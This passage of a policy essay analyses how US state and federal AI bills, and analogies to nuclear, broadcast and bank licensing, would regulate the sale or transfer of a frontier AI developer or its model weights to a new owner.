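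A court would probably read the penalty clause as applying to developers that should have filed. The clause covers "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure "as required by this section", and a lawyer for the state might argue that this includes Birch. But the section requires disclosures only from large frontier developers, and the Act never defines a large frontier model.

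Birch might stay outside the law even if it modified the model. Suppose Alder used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it, and Birch retrains it with another 10^24. The new version is still a frontier model, because the Act counts the original training along with later changes. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, and Birch has used only 1 percent of that amount. The state could argue that Birch trained the new version and so used all the computing power that went into it. That reading is weaker, because the Act refers to the computing power that "the person has used".

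Alder's safety framework would not have stopped the sale. The Act requires a framework to cover protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, but Alder's management authorized this transfer.

The table shows how the law would apply to different purchases, assuming that Alder is a large frontier developer with private owners.

| What Birch does | Who must file a statement | Who must have a safety framework |
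|---|---|---|
| Buys all of Alder's stock | Alder, because its owners have changed | Alder, which Birch now controls |
| Buys the weights, and is already a large frontier developer | Birch | Birch, under its own framework |
| Buys the weights, has never trained a frontier model, and runs this one unchanged | Not Birch | Nobody, for this model |
| Buys the weights and retrains the model slightly | Probably not Birch | Probably nobody, for this model |
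| Starts training its own model above 10^26 operations | Birch, if it and its affiliates have enough revenue | Birch, if it and its affiliates have enough revenue |

The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. If investors set up Birch just for the purchase and it had no affiliates, it could train a new frontier model and still avoid the duties of a large developer for at least its first year. It would have to meet only the law's requirements for smaller frontier developers, such as incident reports and a basic report on each new model.

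The gap matters more when the buyer only wants to run a finished model, such as an investment fund that buys the weights of a bankrupt developer. The leading AI companies train their own models, so a sale from one to another would leave the weights with a company the law covers. A corporate group could also move a model to a sister company that has never trained anything, since the Act counts affiliates' revenue without placing its duties on them. And a company that licenses a model and hires the people who made it, without buying the model or its developer, might not trigger a filing.

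New York's legislature has already rewritten the Act once. In 2026 it repealed and replaced the article it had passed the year before. The new article has no clause that makes the recipient of a model responsible for it.

California's SB 53 has much the same gap. It also defines frontier developers by training, and it counts affiliates' revenue only to decide which developers count as large. It has no equivalent of section 1428, so developers do not have to tell the state who owns them, even after a sale. SB 53 was already in force when SpaceX bought xAI. If xAI met the law's thresholds, it had to publish and follow a framework before and after the sale, but the law gave California no power to approve or reject the new owner.

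## Proposals to license AI developers

New York and California regulate frontier developers but don't decide who may become one. Some members of Congress want to go further. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would make every AI company obtain a federal charter. Other proposals would license the companies' auditors or make developers submit their models for testing. These plans are mainly meant to prevent harm from AI, but each would also affect what happens when a company like Birch buys one like Alder.

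### The National AI Charter Act

Rep. Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a national AI charter system on October 1, 2026. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) calls the charter's requirements a "mandatory price of entry into the AI industry". Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

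A charter would be a license in the full sense, so Birch would need its own to run Alder's weights if it counts as an "AI company". The framework does not define that term, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out. If it means a company that builds models, Birch would not be covered, just as it would not be in New York. If it means anyone who runs a model, many ordinary businesses might need charters. Jayapal's office wrote that the charter "would be required to operate AI", which suggests the broader meaning.

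If Birch bought Alder's stock instead, Alder would keep its charter and remain bound by its terms. Its board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and its independent chief safety officer would report to that board. Executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Birch could not remove these safeguards by rewriting Alder's bylaws, as SpaceX could have done with any safety committee at xAI.

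It is less clear whether anyone would examine Birch. Jayapal argued for charters in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026). Neither that article nor Broadband Breakfast's account of the framework mentions a rule on selling a chartered company. Without such a rule, a developer chartered in 2028 and sold in 2029 might not have to justify its new ownership until 2038.

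Copying the national bank charter would not automatically subject AI companies to review when they change owners. Congress created national banks in the 1860s but did not give regulators a general power to stop individuals from buying control of them until 1978. Common Dreams reported in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's plan by comparing AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. Banks and nuclear operators do face a review when they change owners, but Congress had to provide for that review as well as the license.

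The framework does restrict what AI companies and their owners may combine. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies could not operate in search or social media, or own retailers, banks or drug companies. The framework would also ban cross-shareholdings and overlapping boards. xAI, as it was when SpaceX bought it, could hardly have obtained a charter, because it owned both a social network and an enormous computing cluster.

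These limits would block some buyers because of the businesses they already own, but an investment fund with no technology holdings and no interest in safety could still buy Alder. The limits might also leave a developer in financial trouble with few buyers, because the cloud companies that could most easily afford it would be ineligible.

The $1 billion line also complicates acquisitions. Suppose the new authority chartered Alder when it was worth $900 million, and Birch then offers $1.2 billion for it. The offer suggests that Alder has crossed the line, so Congress might have to vote on its charter. The bargaining would be less restrained than it is over FCC mergers, because Congress has no deadline for the vote and need not give reasons, and Birch's rivals could lobby every member.

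### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill, which would not license developers, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them by their own and their affiliates' revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

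| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

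The registration clause closely follows New York's, but a large developer would have to renew its disclosure statement every year and also by the day a model changes owner. The penalty is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this would be the first federal registry of frontier developers. But the clause only requires filing. The Commerce Department could not refuse a buyer and might first learn of a sale on the day it closed.

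The bill also shares New York's largest gap, because a buyer that has never trained a frontier model could run Alder's model without taking on any of these duties.

A share sale could also reduce a developer's duties. Suppose Alder belongs to a technology group that earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over three years. Alder accounted for $1 billion of the revenue and $6 billion of the spending. As part of the group, Alder is a very large developer and needs a licensed verifier. If the group sold Alder to an investment fund with no other AI business, Alder's own AI spending would be below the $10 billion line. The bill applies its size test on the first day of each month, so Alder might be able to dismiss its verifier within weeks, unless the Commerce Department counted its former affiliates' past spending.

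The definition of an affiliate adds to the uncertainty. Read literally, it covers only companies connected through an intermediary, so a parent that owns a developer directly might not count. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might well interpret the definition more broadly, but it matters because the law uses affiliate status to decide who has which duties.

### Licensing the auditors

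The FRONTIER Act would create one kind of license, for the "independent verification organizations" that assess very large developers. Before granting a license, an under secretary of commerce would have to find that the organization was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete, or if a material change compromised the organization's independence. A verifier that sold itself to an AI company would therefore lose its license, but the bill has no equivalent provision for a developer taken over by an unsuitable owner.

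Revoking a verifier's license would stop it from verifying, but its client could hire another verifier and continue to run its models. If the client refused to do so, it would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation and a possible court order to comply. A year of such fines would equal about a fifth of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier but would be a minor expense for the largest.

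Still, the verifiers would do some of the work of a licensing agency after a sale. If Birch bought Alder and weakened Alder's framework, the verifier would assess whether the new framework was adequate, whereas New York only requires Alder to publish the change. A verifier that concluded its earlier approval was no longer valid would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department. The department could also order an extra assessment to monitor a significant change in risk, and a new owner's dismissal of the safety staff would probably qualify.

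However, the verifier's conclusions would have limited force. Under the bill as introduced, Alder would have to describe how it planned to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would give its opinion of those plans, but the bill does not clearly require Alder to carry out the recommendations. Birch could also replace a demanding verifier with a more lenient one, unless the department's regulations prevented it.

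Trahan seems to have seen part of the problem. On November 19 she outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

### Orders that follow the model

The bill's strongest powers are for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including use of the model inside the company, if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is roughly a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

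Such an order would bind the developer's "successors and assigns", so if Alder sold Birch the weights while under an order, Birch would have to obey it. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, including any that Birch made. Penalties for defying an order could reach $10 million a day and, if the defiance was willful, ten years in prison.

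The order would not last long, though. A provisional order lapses within 45 days, and a final one after 90 more unless the secretary renews it. To renew it, the secretary must make a new finding about a *frontier developer's* use of the model. By then Alder would no longer have the model, and Birch would not be a frontier developer because it had trained nothing, so Birch's lawyers could argue that the secretary had no power to renew the order. The secretary would also struggle to issue a new order against Birch, even if Birch caused a danger that had not existed under Alder.

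The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers some protection from the kind of informal pressure that Anthropic and OpenAI faced in 2026. It might also prevent another agency from using a merger review to impose safety conditions because of such a risk.

### What the states could still do

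As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The auditing category includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers get approval before training or releasing a model, so a state could not fill the federal gap with its own license.

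For this purpose alone, the bill defines a developer to include a company that merely owns a model. Birch would therefore be protected from state duties as a developer, even though it would not count as one for federal duties. The definition excludes companies that only deploy a model, which might let a state regulate Birch, but Birch would point out that it also owned the weights. The sponsors probably did not intend this result.

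Trahan's revisions would turn the bar into a "federal floor" that lets more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). States could then presumably screen buyers themselves, and a single sale might need approval in several states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has warned about this kind of fragmentation in opposing state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that Trahan had not released the revised text.

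### Approving models instead of owners

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would ban anyone from deploying such a system without taking part in the program, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Participants would have to hand over information, but deployment would not depend on a particular test result. Because the ban covers any "person" who deploys a system, it would probably apply to Birch as well as Alder. But the department would evaluate the system, and nobody would have to decide whether Birch was fit to own it.

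The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November 2026, would come closer to requiring permission. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial modifications, and releasing it would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This resembles the non-objection regime for bank purchases, except that the model needs clearance, rather than the purchase. If the NSA had cleared Alder's model and Birch bought it without changing it, the sale alone would apparently not lead to another review.

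Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a company that offers a system to others only if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A company that had just bought the system would have earned nothing from it in that year, so the company might be exempt when regulators knew least about it.

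### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Jayapal's was still a framework rather than a bill. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending there in September. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

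The next Congress will be friendlier to AI regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the midterm elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, will join the House leadership and is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Some Democrats may prefer to start again with stronger safeguards rather than accept compromises from the old Congress.

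President Trump, who has opposed legislative restrictions on the industry, can still veto any bill Congress passes. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. A law on testing or auditing, which has sponsors in both parties, looks much more likely than a charter for every AI company.

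### The argument over licensing

AI licensing had powerful supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. In July, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* as one way to enforce safety standards for the most capable models. In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress enacted none of this, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

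The best argument for licensing is that duties must be tied to a permission, as the sale of Alder's weights showed. Under a charter, anyone who wanted to operate the model would first have to accept the duties.

Opponents can reply that Congress could solve most of this problem without a license. A law requiring anyone who runs a frontier model to have a safety framework would bind Birch as soon as it switched the model on. Changing one definition in the FRONTIER Act would achieve this and close the Act's largest gap. But a general law contains only duties that apply to everyone, so it could not carry over a duty specific to Alder, such as giving one testing institute a month with each new version. It also would not let anyone examine Birch before the sale. Supporters of licensing have a stronger case if they rely on these two advantages of a license.

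The usual objection is that licenses keep new companies out. This applies especially to Jayapal's framework, under which a startup with a dozen employees might need a charter, an independent chief safety officer and three reserved board seats. Supporters can answer by exempting small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does for most of its duties. But an exemption based on past spending also helps a buyer like Birch, which may have spent almost nothing on training. A threshold based on model size would avoid this problem.

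Opponents also worry that the largest developers would capture the licensing agency. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape AI legislation in New York and Illinois before it passed, according to a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Supporters can fairly answer that this happened without licensing. But licensing lets officials grant or refuse permission to one company at a time, and the FCC's handling of Paramount shows how they can use that power. Listing the permitted grounds for refusal, as the bank law does, would limit this danger, while having Congress vote on each large company would increase it.

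Delay is a bigger problem for company sales than for model releases. A developer that is running out of money can lose its best engineers while an agency studies the buyer, and they may be the ones who know how to run the model safely. A deadline like the one for bank purchases would help, though an overworked agency might miss it.

The agency might well be overworked or lack people who understand the technology. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers would keep up better. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for relying on the industry's specialists and leaving the Commerce Department to set standards and handle emergencies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, replies that outside testers lack the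 capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers.

Licensing auditors takes expertise too, because the government has to judge their methods. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a reasonable criticism, since the bill creates the under secretary's job in a definition and the only fees it provides for cover the cost of the registry. Trahan's revisions would establish an Office of AI Security, and Jayapal would use charter fees to fund the authority she proposes.

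The objection about expertise is weaker for a review of owners. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes rare skills, but checking whether Birch has enough money, has kept its past promises and plans to retain Alder's safety staff is closer to what banking and nuclear regulators already do.

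## What an AI equivalent would need

A legislature that wanted someone to examine Birch before it took over Alder could copy much of the law from nuclear power, radio and banking. It would have to write other parts from scratch because Alder's weights, unlike a reactor, can be copied and sent abroad by anyone with access to them. The table compares the three licensing regimes with two arrangements that already cover some AI developers: California's memorandum with OpenAI's nonprofit and section 1428 of New York's AI law.

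| | NRC | FCC | Change in Bank Control Act | California memorandum | New York section 1428 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Direct or indirect transfer of a license, or of any right under it | Assignment of a license, or transfer of control of its holder | Power to vote 25% of a class of shares or to direct the bank; a presumption of control from 10% in some cases | The nonprofit's plan to consent to a change in control or another listed change | A new owner of the model, or a material change in reported facts such as the developer's owners |
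| Who decides | NRC staff, whom the Commission can overrule | The Commission or its staff | The bank's federal regulator | The nonprofit, unless the attorney general wins in court | Nobody |
| Test of the new owner | Skill, money and limits on foreign control | Qualifications, and whether the deal serves the public interest | Six grounds for refusal, including finances, competence and integrity | None | None |
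| Does silence mean yes? | No | No | Yes, after 60 to 180 days | Yes, after 21 days | No approval needed |
| What conditions can cover | Matters within nuclear law, such as insurance and cleanup money | Almost anything the FCC links to the public interest | Risks of the particular purchase | Whatever the two sides agreed in 2025 | Nothing |
| Penalty | Orders, fines, loss of the license | Fines, loss of the license | Fines, forced sale of the shares, cease-and-desist orders | None set, but the attorney general can sue | $1,000 a day, and possibly up to $1 million for a first violation |

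### Choosing what to license

The law has to begin with a ban on unlicensed activity, which legislators could attach to training, models, companies or weights.

A license for large-scale training would be fairly easy to police, because few companies have enough computers to train a frontier model. But Birch could run Alder's finished model for years without training anything. A license for each model, along the lines of the testing bills in Congress, would cover Birch if it applied to anyone who ran the model. The tests would show whether the model was dangerous, but not whether Birch would keep watching for misuse.

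Like a bank charter, a company license works well for share sales because the regulator can review whoever takes control of the holder. The weak point is defining which companies need one. If possessing model weights required a license, Birch would need one as soon as it received a copy, but so would cloud companies that store the weights and outside experts who test them.

An NRC reactor license ties a particular company to a particular plant, and an AI license could similarly name the company and list its models. The company would need the license to train a frontier model, keep its weights or run it. The threshold for needing a license should depend on all the computing power that went into the model, whoever paid for it, so that Birch couldn't avoid the requirement by buying a finished model. Alder's customers would not need a license if they used the model over the internet while Alder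 kept the weights. Cloud companies could work under Alder's license, with security duties of their own.

None of this helps once a developer has published its weights for anyone to download, because a buyer like Birch could get the same model free without being reviewed. The regulator would have to deal with publication before the weights came out.

### What counts as a takeover

The Change in Bank Control Act has the best trigger for share purchases because it combines a fixed percentage with a test of actual power. The NRC's rule is better for other kinds of deals because it covers any disposal of the license or a right under it. An AI law would need both, and would need to extend the NRC's wording to model weights and the rights to use them.

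Staff are harder to cover. Reactor operators who change jobs can't build a copy of the plant for their new employer, but AI engineers can come close to rebuilding their old employer's models, and they also know which safety tests found problems. The law shouldn't stop them from changing jobs, but it could treat hiring and licensing together as a transfer. For example, a company might need approval if, within twelve months, it obtained rights to a developer's models or training software and hired at least a fifth of the developer's technical staff. The fraction would be arbitrary, as 25 percent is, and buyers would try to stay just below it.

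A regulator could at least require AI developers to report smaller departures. The Federal Reserve says a bank must promptly report a new chief executive or director after a change in control. A similar rule could require an AI developer to report new heads of safety and security. The departure of a whole testing team may matter more than a new director.

### A standard for buyers

An AI regulator can take most of its standard from banking and nuclear law, which require the buyer to have the money, competence and honesty to do the job. The regulator should also examine the parent company and the people behind the purchase, as banking agencies do, rather than follow the NRC's narrower approach at Indian Point.

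Banking regulators also consider how a purchase will affect the bank's resources. The Federal Reserve weighs the buyer's debt payments and how likely the buyer is to make unreasonable demands on the bank. An AI regulator would have to consider computing power as well as cash. If Birch borrowed heavily to buy Alder, it might move computers from safety testing to products that earn money. The regulator could ask how much computing power Alder's safety teams had before the sale and would have after it.

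According to the eCFR, a buyer applying to the NRC must also agree to limit access to Restricted Data, a legal category of secret nuclear information, and the NRC may ask about the buyer's safeguards against radioactive hazards. In an AI equivalent, Birch could have to show how it would guard Alder's weights before receiving them.

A regulator would find it harder to judge Birch's competence than a nuclear company's. The NRC has decades of experience with what it takes to run a reactor, but nobody has an equally settled standard for running a frontier model. A regulator that rejected Birch as incompetent might struggle to defend the decision in court. A decision based on Birch's finances, past violations and staffing plans would be easier to defend.

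### Duties that outlast the sale

The NRC is also right to keep a plant's existing commitments in force by default after a transfer. Indian Point's buyer took over the plant's commitments and could change them only through NRC procedures. An AI license could incorporate the developer's safety framework in the same way, so that Birch would need the regulator's agreement to weaken it.

The law could use the FCC's "successors and assigns" wording to make conditions specific to a deal bind later buyers. It could also borrow the banking rule that lets an agency punish a breach of such conditions without first proving that the conduct was unsafe. A duty to guard model weights should have no fixed end date, but the holder could ask for release once models that anyone can download have the same abilities.

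The main difficulty is that model weights can be copied. Entergy no longer had Indian Point after selling it, but Alder could sell its weights and still have a perfect copy, perhaps in a forgotten backup. Alder and the buyer would then both have the same model. The regulator could require Alder either to delete its copies or to remain licensed, though it couldn't easily check that Alder had deleted everything.

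Alder could itself try to attach duties to the weights through its license terms, but those terms may not bind later holders. Standard open-source licenses rely on copyright, which requires a human author. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, although the courts have not settled the question. Without copyright, Alder might have only its contract with Birch to rely on, and a third company that received the weights from Birch would not have signed that contract.

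### Money for a developer that fails

The NRC's trust funds and EchoStar's escrow account both set money aside in advance so that the company could not spend it on other things. An AI developer would need a similar fund to pay for guarding its model's weights and watching for misuse if it went bankrupt, until a suitable buyer was found or a custodian deleted the model.

Suppose this work would cost $40 million a year at Alder, and finding a buyer might take eighteen months. The regulator could require Alder to keep $60 million with an outside trustee to cover that period, and require Birch to add to the fund if its plans would raise the cost. The rules should list what the trustee may pay for and exclude claims by Alder's affiliates. Without such limits, the money might go to a fashion show, as some did at Indian Point, or to sister companies, as nearly happened at EchoStar.

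The fund could not cover a catastrophe. Engineers can roughly estimate the cost of dismantling a reactor, but the damage a frontier model might do has no obvious upper limit. A developer would need insurance or very large reserves to cover such damage, and a transfer review could do little more than check that Birch had as much coverage as Alder.

### Deadlines

The bank Act's timetable would suit a struggling developer, and a banking agency can also clear harmless deals early by announcing that it does not intend to disapprove them. But letting a deal go ahead when the agency misses its deadline is more dangerous for weights than for shares. An agency that overlooks a bad shareholder can make him sell his shares later, but no order can reliably retrieve weights from a buyer that has copied them.

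An AI law could therefore set different defaults for share purchases and weight transfers. Birch could buy shares in Alder if the regulator missed its deadline, but it could not receive the weights until the regulator agreed in writing. The requirement for written agreement would have to apply even after Birch controlled Alder. Otherwise, Birch could buy the shares and have Alder send it the weights the next day. Any hearing for opponents should also take place before the weights move. The NRC could approve the Indian Point transfer first and consider objections later because it could still give orders to whoever owned the plant.

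The bank Act's exemptions would also need changing for AI. A lender that takes over a bank's shares when a borrower defaults on a loan made in good faith can notify the Federal Reserve afterwards. Alder's lenders should not be able to seize its weights and notify the regulator later. The NRC's rule has no such exception, and the agency may ask for a court order confirming the new holder's right to the plant. In an emergency, the AI regulator could let a temporary custodian guard and run the model, but not release new versions, while the regulator reviewed buyers.

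### Sanctions and borders

All three licensing regimes have strong penalties, but an AI regulator might hesitate to revoke Alder's license if hospitals and banks were using its model, much as New York backed down over Charter. The regulator would need milder sanctions, such as fines based on revenue or a ban on new releases while the existing service continued. The most useful sanction to copy is probably banking's forced sale of shares, because it removes a bad owner without shutting down the business.

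These sanctions work best on a company that has to stay in the country. Holtec could not have moved Indian Point abroad, but Birch could send Alder's weights to a data center in another country within hours and restart the service there. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, argues that the comparison with bank supervision fails at national borders, and the one with product recalls fails because nobody can recall weights.

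The law could treat moving weights abroad as a transfer that needs consent, with criminal penalties for the executives responsible. It could also require foreign buyers to accept the jurisdiction of American courts, as the FDIC generally requires of foreign bank owners. Export controls would help too. These measures should deter companies with American offices, customers or chip suppliers, which probably include most plausible buyers. They would do little to deter a company that had already left the United States and was willing to give up the American market.

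### Keeping out unrelated demands

Even if an AI law had a short list of grounds for refusal, like the bank Act's, companies could still offer "voluntary" promises to get a faster answer, as the Skydance case suggests. The law should therefore apply the same limit to promises as to grounds for refusal, letting the regulator accept a promise only if it reduces a risk from the developer's models and requiring a written explanation of how it does so. Birch could promise to keep Alder's testers, but the regulator could not accept a promise about where Birch would put its headquarters.

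This limit is harder to apply to AI than to banking because AI systems produce speech. A condition that Alder's chatbot refuse to explain how to make nerve gas clearly serves the purpose of the license, but it is less clear that a condition requiring political fairness does, and officials could use it to reward opinions they like. The statute should explicitly rule out conditions on political viewpoints.

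The regulator should also have to publish proposed conditions for comment before approving a deal, since SpaceX's new targets and Skydance's promises both arrived too late for formal comment.

### Three ways to take over Alder

Suppose Alder is a privately owned large frontier developer whose founder holds 45 percent of the votes. Birch, which has never trained a frontier model, could (a) buy 30 percent of Alder's voting shares, (b) buy its weights, or (c) take an exclusive license to its models and hire its team. The first three rows of the table assume that Alder needs a license and that the rules for reactors, radio stations or banks apply to it by analogy. The last row assumes that a nonprofit controls Alder through special shares and has signed an agreement like OpenAI's with the attorney general.

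| Rule | (a) 30% of the votes | (b) The weights | (c) Exclusive license and team |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Consent if Birch gains control | Consent | Consent |
| FCC | Consent if Birch gains control | Consent | Probably consent |
| Change in Bank Control Act | 60 days' notice | No notice, but Birch needs its own charter | Probably no notice |
| New York section 1428 | Alder files a new statement | Alder files a new statement, Birch probably files nothing | Possibly nothing |
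| OpenAI-style notice | No notice | No notice, unless the sale is also a change in control | No notice, unless the deal is also a change in control |

The share purchase is clearest under the bank Act, because 30 percent is above the Act's fixed threshold of 25 percent. The NRC and the FCC would have to look at how Alder worked in practice. With the founder holding 45 percent, Birch would probably not control the company unless its shares came with the right to choose most of the board or veto major decisions. In New York, Alder would have to add Birch to its list of owners. The nonprofit in the last row would still appoint the directors, so it would have nothing to report.

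The NRC and FCC rules work for a purchase of the weights because Birch would need permission to run them, just as someone who buys a transmitter needs a license to broadcast. If Alder kept a copy and continued to run it, Birch would be more like a company building a second reactor, and it would need a new license rather than a transfer of Alder's. The bank Act applies to control of the bank, so it would not cover a purchase of Alder's assets alone. The safeguard would instead be Birch's need for a charter.

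New York's law might also require Alder to publish a report on the model it is selling, if it had never released that model. A frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, and a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The definition of "deploy" in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so selling the weights to Birch would seem to count. Birch might argue that it wanted the model mainly to develop it further, which the definition excludes. Any report would describe Alder's safeguards, but Birch would not have to keep them.

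The license-and-hire deal is the hardest to catch. Alder would keep its shareholders and the title to its models, but few people would be left to run them. The NRC's rule would cover the deal because Birch would acquire a right under the license. The FCC would probably find that Birch had taken control of what the license covered. Under the bank Act, control depends on votes or power over the company's management, and Birch would need neither once the team worked for it. A bank that made such a deal might instead need permission under Regulation H, because the general character of its business would have changed.

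In New York, Alder would have no new owner to report, and ownership of the model would not have changed, although the deployment report might apply if the model was unreleased. Under the OpenAI-style agreement, Birch might need the nonprofit's approval. Startup charters often count an exclusive license of nearly all a company's assets as a "Deemed Liquidation Event", and at OpenAI such an event requires the nonprofit's approval. The attorney general would get 21 days' notice only if the deal was also a change in control.

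### Nvidia's deal with Poolside

Companies already use deals like (c). In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that Poolside, a startup, had used to build AI models. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Nvidia would also offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and invest $1 billion in the remaining company, valued at $12 billion before the investment. Poolside insisted in a letter to its investors that this was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (buying a company to get its staff).

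The investment would give Nvidia about 7.7 percent of Poolside. That is below the 10 percent at which banking agencies begin to presume control, but above the 5 percent at which New York requires owners to be named. Poolside planned to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027, so they could expect something close to the proceeds of a sale.

Poolside's founders are staying, and its license is non-exclusive, so it can keep using the software. This makes the deal milder than Birch's, but it also shows how easily a buyer could avoid a law that covered only exclusive licenses. Non-exclusive licenses are usual in such deals, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). The buyer may not mind the seller still using the technology if most of the people who understand it have left.

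Nvidia had made a similar deal in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* reported that Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive license and hired Groq's chief executive and most of its software engineers and hardware designers. Groq kept a cloud business, and investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion in August 2026. Groq does not mainly develop models, so the deal raised different safety questions from Birch's, but a buyer could use the same structure for a frontier developer. A trigger based on both hiring and licensing would probably have covered Groq. Whether it would have covered Poolside depends on what share of the technical staff those 109 people made up.

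### A statute that binds the recipient

Some of this could work without a licensing agency. The simplest step is to make whoever receives a model responsible for it, as a bill passed by New York's legislature in June 2025 did. Under that bill, a company that received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became a "large developer" with all of a large developer's duties, as Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains. The governor signed the bill that December but negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement does not include the clause on companies that receive a model.

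The old clause would have bound Birch after an ordinary purchase of the weights. But it applied only if the seller kept none of the rights, so Birch could have avoided it by letting Alder keep a license to its own model. It would not have covered a deal like Poolside's either. The reference to intellectual property was also risky, because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. A better clause would cover anyone who obtained the weights of a frontier model, or ran it from their own copy, whatever rights the seller kept.

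An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably limit or avoid liability and that structure would frustrate the law's penalties. Such a rule would make it harder for Birch to put Alder's model in an empty subsidiary.

A legislature could go further and make the recipient follow the seller's published framework until the state accepted a new one. That would preserve some of Alder's promises as well as the duties that apply to everyone. But someone would have to judge the new framework, because if Birch only had to publish its own, it might replace Alder's within a day of the transfer. A recipient statute also applies only after the transfer, so the state could use it to punish an incompetent buyer for breaking the rules but not to stop that buyer from getting the weights.

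### A filing rule with a waiting period

New York could instead require developers to report a sale at least, say, 60 days before it closes. That would give officials time to question Birch, and Alder's staff and customers time to object. The rule could cover license-and-hire deals too. Apple made such a deal when it agreed to hire staff from Huxe, an AI audio startup, and took a non-exclusive license to its technology. Appleosophy's *Apple Strikes Acqui-Hire Deal With Huxe, Founded by Ex-NotebookLM Developers* reports that the deal appeared in a public European Union database of filings under the Digital Markets Act.

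A waiting period would not give officials legal grounds to block a sale. California's attorney general can rely on charity law against OpenAI's nonprofit, but for an ordinary developer he would have to find some other law that the sale broke, and selling a model to a careless buyer may not break any. Companies would also quickly learn which of the officials' questions they could safely ignore. The rule would nevertheless impose little burden and be worth having, mainly because the public would hear about a sale while Alder still had the weights and could cancel it.

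### Government purchasing terms

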